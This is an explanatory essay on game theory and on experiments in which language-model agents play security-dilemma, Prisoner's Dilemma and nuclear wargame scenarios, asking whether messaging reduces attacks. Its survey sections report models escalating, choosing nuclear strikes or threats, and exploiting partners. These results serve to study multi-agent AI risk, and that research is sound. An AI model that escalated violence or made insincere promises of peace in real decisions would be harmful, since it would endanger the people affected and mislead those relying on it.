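# Communication and Signalling as a Way to Reduce Conflict Among Language Model Agents

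## The security dilemma and the language models that play it

A language model is a program trained to produce text. It acts as an agent when it receives a role and a history and repeatedly chooses actions. In the simplest game of attack and restraint, two agents choose "attack" or "do nothing" at the same moment. In some experiments they attack less often when they can send each other messages. The usual explanation is that messages build reciprocity and trust. Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and trust means the probability that an agent, judging by its actions, assigns to the other's restraint. Whether communication reduces conflict is a question in Cooperative AI, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes as research on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. The paper counts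 communication among the capabilities that cooperation needs, and notes that trust and deception become problems when the agents' interests overlap only in part.

### Four payoffs and two games

Game theorists use four letters for the possible payoffs of such a choice. An agent that attacks a peaceful partner gets T, the temptation payoff, and the partner gets S, the "sucker" payoff. Each agent gets R, the reward, if both hold back, and P, the punishment, if both attack. Typical values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

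| Own choice | Other does nothing | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Attack | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Any game with the order T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. An agent with a peaceful partner scores 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the partner attacks, the agent scores 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better whatever the partner does, and two agents that both see this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual attack is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

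An agent has a reason to attack even without fear. If it were certain that its partner would show restraint, it would still attack to get the payoff of 5.

Swapping T and R changes that. If mutual restraint yields 5 and attacking a peaceful partner yields 3, the game is a Stag Hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied the story to relations between states. The best response to restraint is now restraint (5 against 3), while the best response to attack is still attack (1 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual attack, and the only reason to attack is doubt about the other agent. Attacking becomes the better choice when the probability that the other agent will show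 restraint falls below a level called the trust threshold.

To study more than two agents, researchers often use the public goods game. Each player holds some coins and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all players. If there are four players and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6, each coin given returns 1.6 coins to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it. All four earn more if everyone gives than if no one does, but each player earns more by keeping its own coins, whatever the others give. Keeping one's coins therefore counts as defection, even though it involves no attack on another player.

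### What repetition changes

All this assumes a one-shot game, which the agents play only once. In a repeated game, an agent can respond in each round to what the other did in the round before. Much then depends on whether the agents know when the game will end. If both know that round ten is the last, neither can respond later to what the other does in it, so the Prisoner's Dilemma argument for attack applies in full. Since both will then attack in round ten whatever happens in round nine, the same argument applies to round nine, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts attack in every round.

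The argument fails when the agents do not know which round will be the last, because it has to start from the last round. Take the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 again, and suppose that each round has a four in five chance of being followed by another, so that the game lasts five rounds on average. An agent can always attack, or it can play grim trigger, which means doing nothing until the other attacks and attacking in every round after that. Two grim-trigger agents earn 3 a round, or 15 in all. An agent that always attacks a grim-trigger partner earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the four further rounds it can expect, or 9 in all, while its partner earns 4 in all. Two agents that always attack earn 5 each. These totals of 15, 9, 5 and 4 have the same order as the payoffs in a Stag Hunt. The order depends on the chance of another round, and if that chance is below one half, always attacking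 earns more against a grim-trigger partner than playing grim trigger does.

Jervis likewise wrote that an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be analysed much like a Stag Hunt, because each side would give up its power to attack if the other were similarly restrained.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is a concept from international politics, where no authority can enforce an agreement. Jervis defines it as the problem that many of the means by which a state tries to become safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy threatened any country with a coast or colonies, whatever Britain intended. In a game with only two moves, the dilemma is that each side would accept peace but fears that restraint will leave it open to attack. An agent preempts when it attacks because it expects to be attacked, rather than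 because it wants what the attack would gain.

Jervis also identified three ways to make cooperation more likely: raising the rewards of cooperating, lowering the rewards of defecting, and raising each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. Most of the messages in these experiments are cheap talk, meaning that they bind no one and sending them doesn't change the payoffs. If the agents care only about payoffs, such messages can reduce conflict only by changing what the agents expect of each other. A costly signal carries evidence of the sender's intentions because sending it lowers a hostile sender's payoff more than a peaceful sender's.

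*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and that a security dilemma need not have the effects commonly attributed to it. This is a serious objection to using the games to draw conclusions about governments. It has less force against the experiments as studies of language models, because the agents are actually playing the games.

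*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes its game as a repeated security dilemma but ranks the outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma order, with unilateral attack as the best. The agents do not know how long the game will last, so restraint can still be worthwhile. But under that ranking an agent could attack out of either greed or fear, and the choice alone does not reveal which.

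### How a language model plays

The only information a language model has about earlier rounds is what the experimenter's program includes in the prompt. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues build each prompt from the payoff table written out as sentences, a record of both players' earlier choices and scores, and a question about which option to choose. The options have neutral labels such as J and F so that words like "cooperate" do not influence the answer. After the model answers, the program adds the answer to the record and sends the next prompt.

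Chupilkin's prompt uses the plain words "attack" and "do nothing", and ranks the outcomes instead of giving them numbers. Each reply must contain an action, a message and a piece of reasoning. In later rounds, each agent sees its own past actions, messages and reasoning, but never the other agent's reasoning. Any attack ends the game, so an agent that receives another prompt can infer that neither has attacked. When the message channel is open, both agents' messages go into a public log that they can read from the following round on, so they make their first choice before seeing any message.

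The reasoning field is an example of private reasoning, which is text that explains an agent's choice and is hidden from the other agents. The explanation need not match the computation that produced the choice. Chupilkin's format puts the action before the reasoning. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), agents write up to 250 words of private thoughts before listing their actions, partly so that the thoughts will shape the actions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) splits each turn further. A model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal of its intentions and an action, which need not match the signal.

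It also matters which models play each other. Rivera and colleagues and Chupilkin use self-play, in which all the agents in a game are copies of the same model, rather than mixed groups of different models. Peace is harder to interpret in self-play, because two copies that receive nearly the same prompt may both hold back just because they are alike, without either one relying on any estimate of the other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling agents how similar the other's decision-making was to their own can also induce cooperation. In one version, agents were given this similarity as a percentage computed from both agents' answers to a benchmark test.

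Copies of the same model can still answer the same question differently. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put every question to each of eight models five times, with the answer options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the prompts about escalation. A single game between two agents is therefore weak evidence, and experimenters have to run the same game many times.

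### What counts as conflict

The studies measure conflict differently. Chupilkin records a war if any agent attacks in any round, while studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma usually report the share of choices that are defections, or its complement, the cooperation rate. These measures can give very different results. If two agents play ten rounds and one defects once, the game counts as a war under Chupilkin's measure but has a defection rate of 5 per cent.

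Wargames offer more than two moves, so measuring escalation in them requires a scale. Rivera and colleagues sort 27 possible actions into six levels of severity and score each level x, from 1 to 6, as 2^x − 4. De-escalation scores −2, an ordinary diplomatic act 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. One nuclear action therefore counts as much as fifteen acts of posturing. This weighting is a judgement about harm rather than a measurement, and the average scores depend on it. Payne uses a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. The models see only verbal descriptions of the options, without numbers or an explicit ranking.

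### Where the experiments came from

Two early studies set the pattern for later work, one using payoff tables and the other a simulated world. Akata and colleagues released the first version of their study in May 2023, with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as players, and published the final version in 2025 with Claude 2 and Llama 2 added. Their best-known result concerns GPT-4 in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. Against a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, GPT-4 never cooperated again. This was a reasonable strategy, since the number of rounds was known and defection was the equilibrium. GPT-4 did return to cooperation when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. In January 2024, Rivera and colleagues simulated eight nations, all run by one model, that acted and exchanged messages over 14 days.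 All five models tested escalated initially, even in a scenario that began without any conflict, where GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In that scenario, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and none for GPT-4 and Claude 2. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

Later work has shown that language models differ so much in such games that it is hard to generalise about them. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including Stag Hunts, public goods games and a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37 per cent for people in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas.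 These two models faced different opponents, because the small models played each other as well as scripted strategies, while the frontier models played only scripted strategies, with one trial per pairing. The difference in opponents cannot explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even right after its partner had cooperated.

The models also behaved differently in the last round, which they knew was coming. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through round nine and never in round ten, as backward induction prescribes for that round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. Cooperation fell across successive small OpenAI models and rose across Google's, so one generation's behaviour does not predict the next's. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo,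 2026) tested five small open models, and none matched the human cooperation rate.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis wargames, 18 between different models and 3 in self-play. No model chose to give way or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Jensen and colleagues used no opposing player and asked models to recommend a course of action. In their escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. These studies mainly compare models, scenarios and wordings. Chupilkin ran a two-agent game both with and without a public message channel, and recorded fewer wars when the channel was open.

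## Why fear can cause an attack, and how much trust restraint needs

An agent that attacks because it expects to be attacked is preempting only if it would have held back had it been sure the other would too. Exploitation, preventive war and retaliation can look the same from outside. Suppose a householder comes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. If the householder would happily let the burglar leave, but shoots because the burglar seems about to shoot, that is preemption. If the burglar wants the silver and shoots a householder who was letting him go, that is exploitation. Preventive war means fighting now to avoid fighting later on worse terms, as when the householder shoots an unarmed burglar who has threatened to come back next week with a gun. Retaliation answers an attack that has already happened, as when the householder fires after the burglar's first shot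 misses.

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) cites Hobbes's *Leviathan*, in which competition makes men invade for gain and "diffidence", or distrust, makes them invade for safety.

Retaliation cannot occur in Chupilkin's game because the first attack ends it. Neither agent grows weaker over the rounds, which removes the usual reason for preventive war. Greed and fear remain as possible motives. One way to tell them apart is to disarm the other side, because an agent that still attacks is not doing so out of fear.

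*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which two participants each received 1,500 yen and had a minute to decide whether to press a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, cost the other person 1,000 yen and disabled the other person's button. An attacker ended up with less money than if neither had pressed. Almost half the participants pressed when both had a working button. When only one of the two had a working button, one participant out of 26 pressed it.

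*The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, a later experiment, found a less clear split. When both sides could attack, 57 per cent of people did, but so did 32 per cent of those who had nothing to fear because only they could attack. The experimenters then added a second button that limited the presser's own losses. Under threat, 46 per cent pressed it and only 13 per cent attacked, about as many as attacked without any threat. Fear seems to have made people want safety, and they attacked for it mainly when they had no other way to get it, as is the case for an agent that can only "attack" or "do nothing".

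### How fear can feed on itself

The burglar example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players who both prefer peace could still end up at war because each keeps adding the other's fears to its own. The burglar may shoot because he thinks I mean to shoot him, which gives me a reason to shoot first, and he can work that out too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) tries several ways to turn this reasoning into a calculation.

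His first attempt lists the probabilities that the other side really wants to attack, that it thinks I want to, that it thinks I think it wants to, and so on. A player has to guess each of these separately because the earlier probabilities don't determine the later ones, so the list cannot show fear growing by itself.

Schelling then gives each player a known probability P of attacking even when it should not, whether from irrationality, a misread payoff or an accident. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. If h = 0.5 and P = 0.2, a player that holds back can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, while one that attacks can expect 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Both players can see that holding back is better, so neither has reason to fear more than the original 20 per cent chance of attack.

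In general, holding back is better as long as P is below 1 − h. If one player's P is 0.8, its opponent will attack in self-defence. The unreliable player can foresee that, so it attacks as well, even if its opponent's own P is zero. Fear therefore either leaves the risk of war unchanged or makes war certain, rather than raising the risk gradually from 20 per cent to 30 and then to 40. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when he let the players move in turn, with each turn representing another cycle of suspicion.

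Fear does build up if the players are nervous instead of calculating. The householder's fright makes him more likely to shoot, the burglar sees this and becomes more likely to shoot too, and that frightens the householder further. Each responds to danger by changing how likely he is to attack, without working out which option is better.

Fear can lead even a calculating government to attack by mistake if it relies on a warning system. Making the system more sensitive means missing fewer real attacks but having more false alarms, any of which could set off an attack. This puts the other side at greater risk of accidental attack, which usually gives it a reason to make its own system more sensitive. Both might prefer less sensitive systems, but neither can easily observe how the other interprets its warnings.

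A language model could resemble either kind of player. The same prompt can produce different answers, so a more alarming history might just make "attack" a more frequent answer, as nervousness would. But a spiral between two agents requires each to see signs of the other's alarm. Without a message channel, Chupilkin's agents can learn only that nobody has attacked between rounds, so any spiral has to take place within one agent's reasoning.

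Communication could cause alarm as well as reassurance. Schelling is optimistic about reassurance in the burglar's case. If the two men could talk and check that they understood each other, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would have a reason to cheat. This requires both to know the basic risks and to prefer peace to a successful attack, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma a successful attack is each player's best outcome.

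### The trust threshold

Schelling's limit on P is a trust threshold, since it requires the probability that the other side holds back to be above h. Similar reasoning gives a threshold for the repeated game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Let q be the probability that the other agent refrains in this round, and d the chance that another round follows. Assume that a war ends all payoffs, and that one peaceful round secures peace for the rest of the game. With probability q, an agent that holds back gets 3 now and 3 in every later round, and the game lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average. If the other agent attacks, it gets nothing. Restraint is therefore worth

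3q/(1 − d).

An agent that attacks gets 5 if the other refrains and 1 if the other attacks, and nothing afterwards. Attack is worth

5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q.

Attacking is worth 1 + 4q. If d = 0, restraint is worth 3q, so attacking is always better. If d = 0.5, restraint is worth 6q and is better when q is above 0.5. If d = 0.8, restraint is worth 15q and is better when q is above 1/11 (about 0.09). An agent that expects a long game can therefore do better by holding back, even when it thinks an attack is very likely.

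In general, the threshold is (1 − d)/(4d − 1), for d above one quarter. When d is below 0.4, the threshold exceeds 1, so an agent should attack even if it is certain that the other will hold back, which is exploitation. When d is above 0.4, an agent that is certain of the other's restraint does better to hold back, so under these assumptions an attack by an agent that maximises its payoff is preemptive in the exact sense.

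With three agents, restraint is better than attacking only if both of the others refrain. Suppose each refrains independently with probability q, and an attacker gets 5 if both refrain and 1 otherwise. When d = 0.5, the chance that both refrain, q², must be above 0.5, so an agent must think each of the others is more than about 71% likely to refrain. If the two others were copies of one model and always made the same choice, the threshold for q would go back down to 0.5.

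The result depends most on the assumption that one peaceful round guarantees peace in every later round. Suppose instead that the other agent refrains with probability q in each round, regardless of what happened before. An agent that always holds back then gets 3 and the chance of another round only if the other agent also refrains, so restraint is worth 3q/(1 − dq). At d = 0.8, the threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.59.

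| Chance of another round (d) | Two agents, one peaceful round secures peace | Three agents, same assumption | Two agents, fresh risk every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attack always better | Attack always better | Attack always better |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

If each round brings a fresh risk, the threshold never falls below one half, no matter how long the game is likely to last. A long future is a strong reason for restraint only if early peace makes later peace more likely.

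Nobody can calculate the threshold that Chupilkin's agents face, because the prompt gives neither payoff values nor a value for d. If attacking a peaceful agent had a payoff of 4 instead of 5, the ranking would be the same, but the threshold at d = 0.5 would be one third instead of one half. Two agents with the same prompt and the same trust in each other could therefore reasonably choose differently.

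All these calculations also assume that the agents know who is playing. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) drops that assumption. In one example, an agent knows that its neighbour will attack it at every later step. If it strikes, it can expect to survive for 2.63 of three steps, compared with 1.91 if it neither strikes nor collaborates. But an undetected agent might attack it for striking, or help it if it held back, so striking is guaranteed to be the better choice only if the agent puts the probability of such an intervention at 0.445 or less.

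### Trust on both sides

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) gives a formula for the threshold in any game of the Stag Hunt type. With peace worth 1 and war worth 0, the threshold is ℓ/(1 + ℓ − g), where g is the payoff for striking a peaceful opponent and ℓ is the loss from being struck. At d = 0.5, the repeated game above has totals of 6, 5, 1 and 0. Rescaling these totals in the same way gives g = 0.8 and ℓ = 0.2, and the formula again gives a threshold of 0.5.

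Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the same payoffs for a game in which each player is either normal, with Stag Hunt preferences, or bad, meaning they always attack. They show that peace needs trust on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that A is normal, but A seriously doubts that B is. A attacks in self-defence, and B expects this and attacks too, even if B is normal.

Even with enough trust on both sides, mutual attack remains an equilibrium in their simultaneous game, as in any Stag Hunt. So q depends on both the other agent's preferences and its expectations.

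Some evidence suggests that people respond to thresholds like these. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, 2024) use a measure called the basin of attraction of always defecting, which is the range of beliefs at which a player would rather defect unconditionally than try conditional cooperation. They report that controlled experiments have validated this measure as a predictor in the two-player repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

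In the button experiments, too, fewer people attacked when restraint required less trust. In the earlier version, waiting was better only for someone at least 82 per cent sure that the other person would wait, if two people who both press are equally likely to be first. Mifune and colleagues changed the endowment to 1,000 yen and the damage to 500, which lowers that figure to 67 per cent. Among participants who knew whether their partner came from their own group or another, about 30 per cent attacked in the earlier version and 19 per cent in the new one. These were separate experiments, so the change in payoffs may not explain the whole difference.

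### When the last round is known

In an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, backward induction predicts attack whatever the payoffs are. But if war ends the game, the prediction depends on the payoffs.

In the last round of a ten-round game, both agents attack and get 1. In round nine, an agent whose partner holds back can attack and get 5, or hold back and get 3 plus the 1 it will get in round ten. Since 5 is more than 4, it attacks, and the same calculation applies to every earlier round. But if mutual restraint paid 4.5 instead of 3, holding back in round nine would be worth 5.5, and the argument would stop there, even though the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. One of Chupilkin's Gemini agents reasoned from round ten back to round one and concluded that attacking at once was the only rational strategy, but that conclusion does not follow from the ranking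 in its prompt.

People often cooperate for a while even when they know which round is the last. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explain how rational and selfish players could do this. In their model, one player, Column, thinks there is a small chance, δ, that the other, Row, can play only tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move.

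Suppose that Row is an ordinary selfish player. If Row departs from tit-for-tat, it reveals that it is selfish, and by backward induction both players then defect until the end. While many rounds remain, Row would lose more from this than it could gain from a single defection, so it imitates tit-for-tat. Column does well by cooperating with a player that behaves this way, whether or not that player is selfish. The number of rounds in which anyone defects therefore has an upper limit that depends on δ but not on the length of the game.

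With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula in Kreps and colleagues guarantees that Row imitates tit-for-tat while more than 6/δ + 2 rounds remain. If δ is 0.1, that is 62 rounds, so a thousand-round game would still have a great deal of cooperation. In a ten-round game, the formula guarantees nothing unless δ is above 0.75, though Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that these limits are loose, and a smaller δ may well produce cooperation in a short game.

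Their game also continues after a defection, whereas tit-for-tat cannot retaliate in a game that ends with the first attack. Doubt about whether the other agent will ever attack can still encourage restraint in such a game. Suppose each agent thinks there is a one in four chance that the other never attacks. Reaching round ten is then worth 1 + 4 × ¼ = 2, so against a partner that holds back in round nine, holding back is worth 3 + 2 = 5, the same as attacking. In earlier rounds, a smaller chance that the other never attacks can be enough to make holding back worth as much as attacking.

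Kreps and colleagues also consider players who each suspect that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploitation. This suspicion can support cooperation, but only if both players have it, and even then they may defect throughout. Doubt about the length of the game can also help. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible with a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, both know that both know it, and so on. Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues in an experiment, reported in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and found that it predicted behaviour well.

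### Why free messages should work through beliefs

If two assumptions hold, talk can reduce conflict only by changing what agents believe. The first is that messages don't change the payoffs or the rules. This is true of Chupilkin's messages, since an agent can promise restraint and attack in the same round without penalty. The second is that each agent chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, given its beliefs.

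A message could prevent an attack by changing a belief other than q. At d = 0.8, an agent with q = 0.3 should attack if it thinks every round brings a new risk, but hold back if it thinks one peaceful round will lead to lasting peace. A proposal to keep the peace from now on could therefore prevent an attack without making the agent more confident about the present round. A message could also change the agent's estimate of how long the game will last.

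A change in belief makes a difference only if it crosses the threshold. At d = 0.5, raising q from 0.55 to 0.95 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 turns an attack into restraint. And in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma there is no threshold to cross, so free messages should have no effect at all. If they do reduce attacks there, one of the premises is false. (Whether an agent should believe a message that costs nothing is a separate problem.)

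One objection to the premise about payoffs is that a message may change what an agent values. The experimenter's payoffs stay the same, but an agent that has promised peace may be less willing to attack, perhaps because its training discouraged lying. Suppose that breaking the promise makes attacking worth c less to the agent, in the same units as the payoffs. At d = 0.5, attack is worth 1 + 4q − c, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to (1 − c)/2. With c = 0.5, the agent needs only q = 0.25 to hold back, even though its opinion of the other agent has not changed.

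Values and beliefs are also connected, because an agent that thinks the other dislikes breaking promises has a reason to take the other's promise seriously. In the basic model of Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, messages carry no information when sending them has no downside, but they become partly informative if the downside differs even slightly between types of sender. To isolate the effect on values, an experimenter could use the one-sided button game and let an agent make a promise to a partner. Since the partner cannot attack, fear could not explain any reduction in the agent's attacks.

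Language models also probably don't always choose by comparing expected payoffs. One of Chupilkin's GPT-5 agents justified its attack by saying that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". This is the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't use q, so raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 would not affect an agent that followed it.

Messages might also work by drawing attention to an option. An agent may attack because it never considered the gains from lasting peace, and a message that mentions them could change its choice without giving it any evidence about the other agent. Chupilkin similarly proposes that the changes between versions of the game worked by shifting which feature of the situation dominated the agents' reasoning. The existence of a channel might have this effect even on the agents' first action, which they choose before reading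 any message. But it might equally lead each agent to expect more restraint from the other, which would be a change in belief rather than in attention.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by having agents forecast the other's next move before choosing their own, as Payne did in the nuclear wargames, and comparing the forecasts with and without a channel. If attacks became rarer while the forecasts stayed the same, that would count against the belief explanation, to the extent that an agent's stated forecast reflects what produces its choice.

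## When a free message deserves belief

A hostile agent can promise peace as easily as a peaceful one. If both make the promise, the listener learns nothing from it about whether the speaker will show restraint. Some economists have therefore asked why anyone would tell the truth when messages don't directly affect payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996) answer in *Cheap Talk* that messages affect payoffs indirectly, because the listener acts on them. If the two sides' interests are close enough, a speaker who misleads the listener suffers from the listener's mistake.

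In their example, a company wants to give a job applicant, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one, depending on her ability, which only she knows. If Sally would be happier in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, and the company learns nothing from the claim.

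Many cases fall between these two. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when a sender's interests partly match the receiver's, the sender in equilibrium reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Suppose a scout knows how serious a danger is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every level equally likely, and wants the listener to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. Exact figures cannot work, because the scout would add 0.1, the listener would learn to subtract 0.1, the scout would then add 0.2, and so on.

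But the scout can say "low" for any danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The listener then estimates the danger at 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A scout who sees a danger of 0.2 wants the listener to believe 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65, the scout truthfully says "low". The only exaggeration on offer is too big to be tempting. If the scout wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no dividing line would work and its words would carry no information. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one.)

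Even when interests match perfectly, there is also an equilibrium in which talk achieves nothing, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker may as well choose messages at random, and the listener is then right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible among people who share a language, because listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Language models also share a language, so disbelief is a more likely obstacle for them than incomprehension.

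Disbelief may be justified, though. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, babbling is the only equilibrium when the sender wants the same action from the receiver in every case. Promises of peace seem to fit that description, because in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, an agent does better if the other cooperates, whatever the agent itself plans to do.

### Two tests for a promise

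Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a message about what the sender will do. A message is self-committing if the sender would want to keep to it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if only a sender who intends to keep to it would want the listener to believe it.

Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and she tells him which restaurant she is going to. If he believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe her. Her message passes both tests, so Farrell and Rabin consider it highly credible.

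The next message is the promise "I will do nothing this period", and the table gives the sender's payoffs in four games. The two repeated games keep the earlier assumptions that war ends all payoffs and one peaceful round secures peace, and d is still the chance of another round.

| Game | Keeps the promise, other holds back | Attacks, other holds back | Attacks, other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
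| One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| One-shot Stag Hunt | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Repeated game, d = 0.3 | 4.3 | 5 | 1 |
| Repeated game, d = 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 1 |

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a sender whose promise is believed earns 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it, so the promise is not self-committing. A listener who believed the promise would still attack, because attacking is the best response to a peaceful partner. The promise is self-committing in the Stag Hunt, and in the repeated game when d is above 0.4.

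A promise not to attack is not self-signalling in any of the four games. A sender that intends to attack always earns more if the other agent holds back, so it always wants the other agent to believe the promise.

Repeated interaction with retaliation does not necessarily solve this. Farrell and Rabin discuss two rival firms, one of which proposes that both restrict output until one of them cheats. The proposal is self-committing, but a firm that plans to cheat would also want its rival to accept. Farrell and Rabin add that the proposal would become self-signalling if the punishment left a cheating firm sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never cooperated.

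That condition is hard to meet. In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with d = 0.8, an agent that tricks a grim-trigger partner earns a total of 9, compared with 5 if the two had fought from the start. The trick earns 5 immediately, so it is worse than fighting from the start only if each later round is worth less than 0 to the cheat. Returning to mutual attack, which is worth 1 a round, is therefore not enough to deter it.

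The timing of messages matters too. Chupilkin's agents read each message one round late. By then, the fact that the game is still going has already shown that the sender held back, so a promise about "this period" is useful only for what it suggests about later rounds.

### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise can be self-committing and still not deserve belief. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes his conclusion that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do". Aumann's payoffs are as follows, with restraint as the cooperative move.

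| Own choice | Other does nothing | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9 | 0 |
| Attack | 8 | 7 |

This is a Stag Hunt, so an agent that trusts the other to hold back should hold back too. But an agent will promise peace whatever it plans to do, because it always does better if the other holds back. That raises its payoff from 0 to 9 if it holds back itself, and from 7 to 8 if it attacks.

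*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) gives the example of a 1935 naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. The paper describes Hitler's policy as an "insincere dovish strategy" of signing treaties that he did not intend to respect while Germany armed.

Farrell, as Charness reports, answers that the order of decisions matters. If the sender has already decided to attack, Aumann is right and its promise is worthless. But if the sender speaks before deciding and expects the receiver to believe its promise, it also expects the receiver to hold back. It then keeps its word, because holding back yields 9 and attacking yields 8. If both sides expect the promise to be disbelieved, the sender attacks and the disbelief is justified. Both sets of expectations are consistent, so logic alone does not settle which will prevail.

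The objection also matters more in some Stag Hunts than in others. With Aumann's payoffs, the trust threshold is 7/8, so a listener that starts out 50 per cent confident that the other player will cooperate needs a lot of persuading. In the repeated game with d = 0.8, the threshold is 1/11, so the same listener would cooperate without any promise.

### Talks between sides that do not know each other's intentions

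Baliga and Sjöström showed that free messages can carry information even when every sender wants the other side to be peaceful. In their model, two players simultaneously decide whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own inclination to arm but not the other's, and the two inclinations are independent. Every player's worst outcome is to be unarmed while the other arms. A small fraction of players would arm in any case. Almost all the rest prefer that neither side arms, but would arm if they expected the other to.

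When players cannot talk, a few aggressive ones can be enough to start an arms race. Suppose that 2 per cent of players always arm, and another 5 per cent arm if they see a 2 per cent risk that their opponent will. The risk is now 7 per cent. If a further 10 per cent arm at that risk, it rises to 17 per cent, and so on. Fear can build up in steps here because players differ in how much risk they will accept. It did not in Schelling's calculation, where both players knew the payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if players' inclinations to arm are distributed in a certain way, an arms race is certain, however few players always arm.

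Each player then sends a hawkish or a dovish message before deciding whether to arm. If players who always arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the probability of an arms race is close to zero. It works because players want both to keep the other side unarmed and to know what the other side will do. A dovish message makes the other side least likely to arm but leaves some doubt about its decision, while a hawkish message removes that doubt but makes the other side more likely to arm.

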